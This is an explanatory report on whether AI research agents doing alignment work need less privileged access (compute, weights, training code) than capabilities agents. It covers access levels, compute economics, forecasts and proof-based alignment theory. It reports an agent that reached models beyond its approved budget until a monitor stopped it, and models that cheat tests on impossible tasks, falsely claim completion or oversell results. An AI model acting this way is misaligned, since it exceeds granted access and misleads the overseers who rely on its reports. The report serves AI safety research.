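# Does automated alignment research need less privileged access than capabilities research?

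## What does "access" mean for an AI that does research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. AI laboratories now give part of both kinds of work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a job queue.

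A research agent's usefulness depends partly on what it is allowed to do. If it cannot start a training run, it has to wait for a person to start one, but if it can start any run it likes, it could waste a lot of money or damage a model before anyone noticed. Such broad permission is a form of privileged access, which means control over a laboratory's compute, model weights, training code, data or network that could do serious harm if misused. If agents can do alignment research with less of this access than they need for capabilities research, a laboratory could speed up its safety work without trusting them with all of its systems.

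### Two kinds of research that look alike

Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, and an aligned system does not have to be clever or good. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives the example of an AI that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer. Alignment and capabilities research involve mostly the same daily work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and it includes both safety and capabilities work in that description.

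In two experiments from August 2026, agents did capabilities research and alignment research in much the same way. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, left an agent for about ten weeks to improve an image-recognition network. It proposed one change at a time, edited the code, submitted a job to a shared cluster, and kept the change if the score rose. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to fix faults such as deception in small language models. These agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), also proposed a method, wrote the code, trained a model, read the score and tried again. The first project is capabilities research because its score measures what a network can do, while the second is alignment research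 because its score measures whether a model behaves as people want.

Scores on safety and capability benchmarks can be closely correlated. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it. MT-Bench, a conversation test that they class as an alignment benchmark, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, higher than the average correlation between one capability test and another (67.5%). The figure does not apply to every safety test, because it comes from 2024 models and pleasing a human reader is only a loose proxy for alignment. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also lists truthfulness as a safety goal with "capabilities externalities", meaning that work on it makes models more capable too. Knowing more does less to help a model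 avoid deception as Chen and colleagues define it, which is stating something the model privately knows to be false.

The skills overlap as well. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes empirical, conceptual and direct alignment work, and thinks an agent that could automate the empirical kind would need almost the same skills as one that automates capabilities research. The two fields then differ in purpose and measurement. To determine whether they also need different permissions, we need to look more closely at what a permission is.

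### The parts of access

"Access" bundles at least five permissions, and a laboratory can grant one without the others.

Compute is processor time, mostly on GPUs, the chips that train and run large models. An agent may have a capped budget, a place in a queue, or the right to push other people's jobs aside.

Access to a model comes in several forms. Query access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Reading internals means seeing the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) and the activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Fine-tuning means training the model further on a relatively small amount of data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) ranks these for outside evaluators, from "black-box" querying up to "white-box" access, which includes both full internals and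 fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate category from internals, along with source code, training data and logs. Separating the two suits research agents better, because an agent can change a model without seeing its internals. In the *RSIGym* research environment (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent sends training data and settings to a service and gets back an identifier for the trained model, which it can then query.

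An AI's access to training code can increase in steps, from reading it to proposing changes to committing them. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent committed its own successful changes, but only to the code of its own experiment. Chen and colleagues' agents could only propose changes. A monitor had to approve the exact code, and any later edit cancelled the approval. Editing a laboratory's main training code is far more serious than editing the code in either study, because later models are trained with it.

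Data permissions cover what the agent may train on and what it may look at. Some data has to stay hidden from the agent for the results to be valid, so Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block its access to one test for each fault.

Network access determines whether the agent can reach the internet or other machines. An agent can still run training experiments without it. Meng and colleagues ran one agent offline for eleven and a half hours, and it trained nine versions of its model. Its final system succeeded on 7 fewer of 267 attempts at command-line tasks than the starting system. An agent with internet access also produced a worse system on the same assignment, with 5 fewer successes. One run of each is too few to attribute the offline agent's result to its isolation.

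RSIGym also shows that a laboratory can set these permissions separately. The agent works in a container without a GPU and uses outside services for compute-heavy work such as training, querying and evaluation. A central service checks every call against the run's permissions and remaining budget. If the experimenters withdraw the training service, the agent can still rewrite the software around the model but can no longer change the model itself. Laboratories can also divide access for people. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI gives outside assessors checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, data or monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

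### Four working levels

Five permissions with several settings each produce too many combinations to compare, so this report uses the four bundles below for the comparison. No laboratory or standards body has adopted them.

| Level | What the agent may do | Who starts the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice-only access | Produce text, proofs or code | People, every time |
| Bounded-experiment access | Run jobs within a fixed budget, on named models, isolated from the laboratory's main systems | The agent, inside the budget |
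| Frontier-model access | Read the internals of the laboratory's leading model, or change that model by training | The agent, on that model |
| Broad cluster authority | Start, resize and reprioritise jobs across the laboratory's compute, and change the training code | The agent, at any scale |

These levels describe what an AI is permitted to do, not how much of the thinking it does. An agent could devise an entire research programme and still have advice-only access. The essay *Automation collapse* grades automated safety work by how much of the thinking the AI does, starting from the case where people write the overall method and AI systems fill in the details.

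Take a small project: testing a training method that makes a language model less deceptive.

With advice-only access, the agent reads the literature, proposes a method, and writes the training script and a recipe for the data. A researcher reads the script, decides whether it is worth running, and launches it. The agent sees only the results that the researcher shares with it.

Chen and colleagues ran almost exactly this project with bounded-experiment access. The target model had about two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the resulting model for honesty and checked that it had not become worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. People chose the fault, the tests, the budget and the rules, but an AI model monitored the code, so they did not approve each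 run.

With frontier-model access, the agent works on the model that the laboratory cares about most. It might read activations to look for signs that the model represents a sentence as false while asserting it, then fine-tune the model and check again. People decide which model the agent may alter and whether to take the altered version any further. Chen and colleagues gave their agent a narrower version of this access. It wrote training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic production model, and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, but it could not propose new training methods. Real arrangements will often fall between two of the levels.

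Broad cluster authority would let the agent finish the project alone. It could decide to run a large trial of the method, take processors from other teams' jobs, and write the method into the code that trains the next model. People would set the aim and review the outcome, perhaps after the fact.

### Compute used and authority to spend it

The amount of compute a project uses is separate from the agent's authority to use it. An agent can write a script that a person then launches on thousands of GPUs, in which case the agent has no authority over the compute even though the project is very large.

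The August experiments show the same separation between compute and permissions on a small scale. Safdar and Saadeldin's project used about 2,400 GPU-hours, and its longest run took six days. Chen and colleagues scored roughly 150 methods per fault at half an hour each, or about 75 GPU-hours of training. Safdar and Saadeldin's project used about thirty times as much compute, on a different mix of chips, yet its agent could submit only one job at a time through a shared scheduler. Agents with equal authority can also spend very different amounts. Meng and colleagues gave six agents $2,500 each across five tasks, and total spending ranged from $162 to $2,084. Chan and colleagues accordingly propose that companies separately track which permissions their AI systems hold and where compute goes.

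The permissions an agent is given on paper can also differ from its real permissions, which are the ones the infrastructure enforces. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, the agent found a way to use models outside its budget and outside the approved set. A monitoring system reported this, and the researchers stopped the run.

An agent with low authority can also cause harm through the people it advises. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes an automated alignment programme whose final product is a probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). An agent can write this estimate with advice-only access. If it is wrong and people believe it, they will carry out the harmful step themselves.

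### Three readings of "needs less access"

On the weakest reading, an AI doesn't need a kind of access if the research can be done without it. That is true of nearly all research, including capabilities research, because a patient person can copy an agent's code onto a cluster, run it, and paste the results back. So this reading hardly distinguishes alignment research from capabilities research.

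On a stricter reading, an AI doesn't need access only if the work goes as fast without it. Relaying experiments through a person can fail that test. Each group of Chen and colleagues' agents had at most 48 hours to get through its 150 or so methods, so a person relaying them would have had to launch one about every twenty minutes, day and night. Human attention is already scarce at Anthropic, where The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. If approval takes two hours, a 30-minute experiment takes five times as long, while a six-day run takes about 1% longer. Advice-only access therefore slows small, quick experiments the most, even though mistakes in them do the least damage. A fixed budget that a person approves once removes most of that delay.

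The third reading is that most of the work's value survives without the access. This is the reading that matters to a laboratory deciding what to permit, and it is the hardest to measure. An alignment team could lose nine experiments in ten and keep most of the value if a few good ideas account for it, or lose most of the value with a single experiment that had to run on the leading model. On any reading, alignment research needs less access only if it loses less than capabilities research does under the same restriction.

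### The claim and its denial

The strongest case for the claim is that capabilities research has to end in a better frontier model, so it eventually needs large runs and the main training code, while much alignment research ends in an argument, a test, or a method that a small model can demonstrate. Commenting in April 2025 on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, Josh You took for granted that capabilities research needs a great deal of compute. He could not think offhand of any safety experiment approaching the scale of training a frontier model, though he added that he did not feel well informed about it. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, which serves outside safety researchers, has 80 A100 GPUs, which is small compared with any frontier laboratory's cluster. On this view, a laboratory could limit all its agents to the first two levels of access and keep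 most of the value of its alignment agents, but it would lose most of the value of its capabilities agents.

Those who deny that alignment research needs less access also start from the compute cluster. The Center for AI Safety does so on the grounds that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days without a break, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is hopeful about automation but includes investment in compute among its conditions. A method that works on a small model also has to be built into the model it is meant for before it can protect anyone.

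Capabilities research does not always need large amounts of compute. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, an agent with a $500 budget for outside services and no GPU of its own raised an open model's score on a mathematics competition from 32% to 98%, partly by improving the software around the model, though the agent had seen the problems while it worked. If that is typical, low access limits both fields to their cheap experiments, and the modest resources used in today's safety research reflect what its researchers could get more than what the problem requires.

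## What access does capabilities research need?

The access that capabilities research needs depends on the kind of work. The agent that raised an open model's mathematics score on a $500 budget did capabilities research with very little access, but a team designing the training algorithm for the next frontier model needs far more. Five kinds of work are worth considering separately: pre-training algorithms, post-training, data curation, agent scaffolding and efficiency.

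### Five kinds of capabilities work

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of it. Researchers improve its algorithms by changing the network's design or the rule that updates the weights, and they can test their ideas on small models first. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have together made training 33 times faster. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions. Progress is slow for people too. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each one per cent of extra speed, and most of their time went on ideas that failed.

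An agent needs only bounded-experiment access for a contest like this. But laboratories care about large models, and results from small ones carry over imperfectly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. If that is right, a team that trained only small models would miss part of the progress. Somebody has to test a new idea near full size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the idea works, somebody also has to write it into the main training code. An agent would need broad cluster authority to do all of this alone.

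Post-training turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or agent. It includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Post-training can take much less compute than pre-training. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed it took between 1% and 30% of the base model's training compute. Post-training changes the model's weights, so an agent that post-trains the laboratory's best model needs frontier-model access. The agent doesn't need to see the weights, as Meng and colleagues' training service showed. The same research on a small open model needs only bounded-experiment access.

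Data curation means filtering, writing or generating the material that a model learns from. An agent can do most of the daily work if it can read the data and query a model. Cunningham and colleagues quote Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", and if he is right, much of capabilities research is handling text and designing practice tasks. Testing whether the new data helps still requires a training run. Data curation is also riskier than you would expect from the amount of compute it uses, because choosing what a model learns from is a way of changing the model.

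Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and check its own work. It doesn't change the model's weights. An agent can improve scaffolding with query access, a test set and a modest budget, or with advice-only access if a person runs the tests. Of the five kinds of research, this is the clearest case of one that makes AI systems more capable with hardly any privileged access.

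Efficiency work reduces the computing resources needed to train or run a model. Much of it concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out one operation on a chip. An agent can rewrite a kernel, time it on a few chips and check that the output hasn't changed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this type of work, where checking a result takes few resources, and less with new network designs, where it takes many. They also point out that some of these gains run out quickly, since a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can only get twice as fast.

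An agent can do scaffolding and much efficiency and data work with the first two levels of access. Restricting it to those levels would hinder pre-training research and post-training of the leading model.

### What the compute pays for

Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments and a fairly small part on the run that produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released.

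These numbers are rough. The OpenAI total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The estimates are also of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of computation is probably lower than their share of spending.

A laboratory could still reserve control of every final run for humans while giving agents permission to work on the activities that use most of its research compute. Whether capped budgets would allow this depends on the size of individual experiments. Thousands of small jobs would fit under a cap, but a handful of near-frontier trial runs would not. Cunningham and colleagues list the make-up of experimental compute among the things outsiders don't know.

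Much depends on setting the cap correctly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and reports that the company split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. Broad cluster authority over the research half would cover several hundred thousand chips.

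### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

Suppose a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers, nearly all of them AI, but no more compute for experiments. Optimists expect a large speedup, because better thinkers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. Sceptics expect researchers to end up waiting for compute, because they think ideas eventually need a test that takes a lot of it, and extra researchers can't reduce the amount required.

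Economists describe this disagreement with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight on compute is a, which lies between 0 and 1, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−r), instead of r. Labour can replace compute fairly well when σ is above 1, but a shortage of either input limits research output when σ is below 1.

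If r = −1, then σ = 0.5 and the function simplifies to Y = 1/(a/K + (1−a)/L). In this example, K and L both start at 1, so output is 1, and labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1.

- If a = 0.5, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 2.
- If a = 0.1, output is 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.

These parameters are illustrative, and neither value of a comes from a measurement of any field. With r = −1, output can never exceed 1/a, where a is the weight on compute, however much labour is added. The ceiling is therefore 2 when a = 0.5 and 10 when a = 0.1, so a field that depends less on compute gains far more from the same number of agents. If alignment research is such a field, abundant AI labour would speed it up more than capabilities research, even if no chips were reallocated.

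Near the ceiling, more labour adds almost nothing to output. With a = 0.5, going from 100 to 200 units of labour raises output from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling compute raises it to 3.9. A laboratory in that position would care a great deal about using its compute well and would be tempted to let agents decide how.

The function also leaves out the compute that AI labour uses. Agents run on chips too, so they can compete with experiments for the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

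### Estimates of how far labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes, and the strength of the shift gives σ.

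Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes the two easy substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, reasoning that experiments have to grow as frontier models grow. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments rises with them.

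In the worked example with a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply output by about 35 if σ = 2.58, but would not increase it at all if σ = 0. Both values fit the same history, in which a unit of compute became cheaper relative to a researcher, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive because frontier experiments grew faster than compute prices fell.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. The size of that ratio doesn't affect σ, but a change in it over time would, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the data and method used. It drops to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the threshold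 of 1 that separates complements from substitutes, when they calculate the price of compute differently.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Their own paper takes a wider view and asks when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. In their model this happens if the product of three responses exceeds 1:

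- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises (about 1, on their estimate)
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve (about 6.5)

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The middle response then has to be at least 1/6.5, meaning each extra point on the index must increase research effort by at least about 15%. To estimate the current response, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points of progress since early 2025, that is about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true response is probably below 9%, though they also expect it to be rising.

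Scarce compute enters this calculation only indirectly, as one reason the middle response might shrink as AI improves. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), two of its authors wrote that the evidence for a bottleneck in compute, data or anything else was not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other models leave out scarce compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute might be a strong complement to research labour, but covers only when AI thinking can replace human thinking.

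A laboratory could get better evidence than any of this from a fairly simple exercise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking managers of alignment and capabilities teams separately would give direct evidence on whether the two fields differ in how much they gain from each.

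### A forecast that scores ten research areas

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a January 2026 forecast of which areas of AI research will speed up tenfold first. It rates five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means automation should help sooner. On the "compute versus labour" factor, a higher score means compute limits the area less.

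| Area | Field | Compute versus labour | Feedback quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Safety | 7.9 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 10.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | 6.8 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| AI control | Safety | 8.1 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 2.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
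| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 4.4 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Data generation and curation | Capabilities | 3.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 5.3 | 9.1 | 7.1 |

(Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on work that is hard for them to check. AI control is the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.)

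The safety areas average about 8.1 on compute and the capabilities areas about 4.5, which means that compute limits safety research much less in this forecast. But safety scores 3.4 on feedback quality, or how easily a researcher can tell success from failure, compared with 7.5 for capabilities. Overall, the forecast is that capabilities research will speed up first.

These scores are weak evidence. The author spent about a week on the project, skimmed some papers and AI-written reports on each area, and rated the areas himself. He then averaged his ratings with ones from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, counting his own more heavily. He also chose the weights for the factors, and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to them. The capabilities areas' overall lead comes almost entirely from feedback quality, and falls from 1.2 points to about 0.1 when that factor is removed from the weighted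 average.

Feedback scores may also become harder to get. One commenter on the forecast argued that capabilities research will become harder to check as models take on longer tasks, since testing a model on week-long tasks takes weeks. He exempted efficiency work, which holds the model's abilities constant, and pre-training, where researchers can measure how well the model predicts text.

The averages also obscure an overlap between capabilities and alignment research. Scaffolding scores 6.6 on compute, almost the same as scalable oversight at 6.8, while pre-training is well below the rest at 2.1. These scores agree with the earlier sorting of the five kinds of work, but the forecast is weak support for it because both rely on much the same common knowledge about what the work involves. Research that needs little compute may also still need privileged access. An interpretability project,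 for example, could use one chip and still require the weights of the laboratory's best model.

### How much of the work agents already do

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on the part that agents play in their research. Each company measured itself.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but runs none of the measured areas fully on its own. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based these estimates on internal work records such as Slack messages, which it rated on a six-step scale developed by Epoch AI. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such numbers because, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says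 Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its own employees'.

Anthropic also found that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July, and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as frontier training. The 6% figure fits the claim that alignment research needs little compute, but it could also result from a laboratory giving safety a low priority. The share may be higher among AI-driven projects because safety work is easier to hand to agents, or because large training runs launched by people swell the overall total.

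OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale a system up.

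If these accounts are accurate, agents already do a large amount of capabilities research, while people still make the decisions that agents could make if they had broad authority over the cluster. Neither company has shown how much this speeds up its research. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its compute had also grown, and the company says compute may become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink.

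On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, to higher-security environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. It reported that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other capabilities work, or at least other training runs, ready for the chips. The figures only cover chip allocation, so they don't measure how much the research on other models was worth compared with the Astra work it replaced.

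## Can conceptual alignment research be done by an AI that only gives advice?

Some alignment research uses no computing power beyond what it takes to run the AI doing it. A researcher may try to work out what honesty should mean for an AI system, how a model could come to deceive its developers, or which measurement would reveal the deception. This takes reading, argument and sometimes mathematics. An AI can do this work with advice-only access, because it only has to produce text for people to read.

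Conceptual alignment research includes defining what alignment aims at, building threat models (accounts of how a system could go wrong and cause harm), developing theory, and choosing what to measure. In the ten-area forecast, alignment theory ranks as the area least limited by compute and the one with the poorest feedback. Most doubts about advice-only research concern feedback.

An AI that only gives advice can still be expensive to run. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues founded Resolution, a non-profit, in 2026 to work on alignment theory and experiments with heavy use of automation. They want to raise $100–150 million at first and expect to spend heavily on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. They also expect that laboratories may demand good security before sharing their newest models. An outside theorist may therefore need query access to a frontier model, but the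 theorist's AI does not need the laboratory's weights, training code or cluster.

### Two ways to divide alignment research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" domains, a single number is enough, such as how well a model predicts internet text. Capabilities research has many of these domains. In what he calls normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was interesting and what it means. This is harder, but they can keep correcting their judgments with new data and check each other's mathematics. He puts much of today's experimental alignment work in this category. In conceptual research, as he defines it, people can't settle a question with experiments or formal methods by the time they need an answer. They rely on thinking and argument, as in philosophy or futurism, and often continue to disagree.

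Whether Carlsmith calls research conceptual doesn't depend on how much insight it takes. Relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but he wouldn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Ideas about deceptive models began as theory, but as AI systems improved, researchers could test some of them.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three kinds of alignment work. Empirical work means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what alignment is. Conceptual work improves that idea, including how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training. He thinks of empirical work as science and direct work as engineering. Only conceptual work can readily be done with advice-only access, because experiments need somewhere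 to run and direct work requires at least some visibility into a real system's training.

He groups benchmark design with conceptual work, although researchers usually design their tests in the middle of an experimental project and he says this is often the hardest part. He does so because he can easily imagine AI automating the rest of the project while somebody else decides what the score should be. Agents could then raise almost any alignment score people gave them, as Chen and colleagues' agents already do for a few well-understood faults, but good benchmarks would be scarce. Designing a benchmark takes almost no compute, though trying it out requires query access to some model.

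Cotton-Barratt's conceptual category covers all theoretical work, including theorems about alignment, but Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people are good at checking it. The difference matters for an AI adviser because theorems are the advice that people can most safely accept from a source they don't trust.

### Why mathematics suits an adviser

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. An AI-led effort has now disproved the conjecture, and Resolution's founders cite the result as a sign that automated alignment research may have become possible. They say the recent Erdős successes came from automation that people developed interactively and then left to run on a large set of well-defined problems.

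An AI that only gives advice needs no privileged access, because it just receives a question and returns an argument. If the argument is a formal proof, a program called a proof assistant can check that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People then don't need to know how the AI found the proof, or whether the AI was careful or honest. They only need to make sure that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

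Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A detective who hears a long, consistent alibi believes it partly because few suspects could invent so much detail. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A formally checked proof is unusual because readers can evaluate it from the output alone. With most other research, readers rely on what they know about the author, and they know less about an AI's habits and motives than about a colleague's.

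Proofs also help with training, because a proof is either correct or not, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from. In a 2026 interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Irving said theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. Resolution's founders think even a rough proof is worth hundreds of experiments for deciding which lines of automated research to pursue.

Informal proofs give less protection. AI systems already produce convincing but false proofs, according to Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

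### Where alignment theory stops resembling mathematics

Some alignment theory has the same form as the Erdős problem. One branch, which tries to explain mechanistically what a model knows, has produced conjectures in complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) that an outsider could settle without caring about AI. Another branch looks for what Resolution's founders call asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if the training time, the amount of data or some other quantity is large enough. An AI that only gives advice could prove theorems like these or find counterexamples.

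But this kind of guarantee applies to a mathematical model of training, and somebody has to decide whether real training resembles the model. Guarantees exist for some learning algorithms, but the founders don't know of any for neural networks and aren't trying to prove one. They plan to prove results under assumptions about training, then bring practice as close to those assumptions as they can. They accept that even with a formal proof, another experiment could add confidence.

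Experiments at OpenAI show how an assumption can fail. Irving had proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems argue opposite sides, and the judge picks a winner. The method works if the honest side can expose the flaws in a false argument. Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested the idea with human debaters arguing about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses, then got stuck on one. A debater could win with a long, complicated false argument whose flaw neither side could locate, because the honest debater could say only that something was wrong somewhere.

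Irving says this problem is easy to model theoretically now, but it was first discovered in an experiment. He adds that nobody has a good solution, and that other methods in which AI systems help to supervise AI systems could have the same problem. The experiment needed people and physics problems, but no training cluster. Low-compute research can still depend on real-world evidence, which an AI that only writes has to get from the people who read its work.

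Definitions are another difficulty, and Resolution's founders remark that choosing good ones may be the hardest part of mathematics. Suppose an AI defines honesty as never asserting what the model represents as false, then proves that some training method produces honest models. A proof assistant could accept every step, but the method might still produce models that mislead people by leaving things out, because the definition doesn't cover omission. A proof assistant can't check whether the definition is good enough, because that depends on what people want from AI systems.

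Threat models and overall strategies are even less like mathematics. Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include Nick Bostrom's early case for worrying about alignment and Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its approach to the safety of advanced AI. Readers can find mistakes in works like these, but they can't run a check that settles whether the whole is right. The founders of Resolution expect their own automation to look more like ordinary AI-assisted programming at first than like the Erdős successes. They expect people and machines to build up a large body of work gradually.

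### How honest work can add up to a wrong answer

In a paper written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to judge whether the next is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not scheming, the programme could end in a confident and badly mistaken safety assessment.

Their argument begins with a distinction from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Some fuzzy tasks cause no trouble. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. Fuzzy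 tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it.

Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They test honesty in artificial situations, or study a weaker model, and then have to judge how far the results apply to a more capable system in real use. Even tasks that seem well defined require judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what the model does.

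AI systems already present poor work as good work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' evaluations of two models from the first half of 2026. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar behavior in everyday use, including overselling results and failing to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. The developers could detect the cheating because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of a threat model don't know the right answer in advance.

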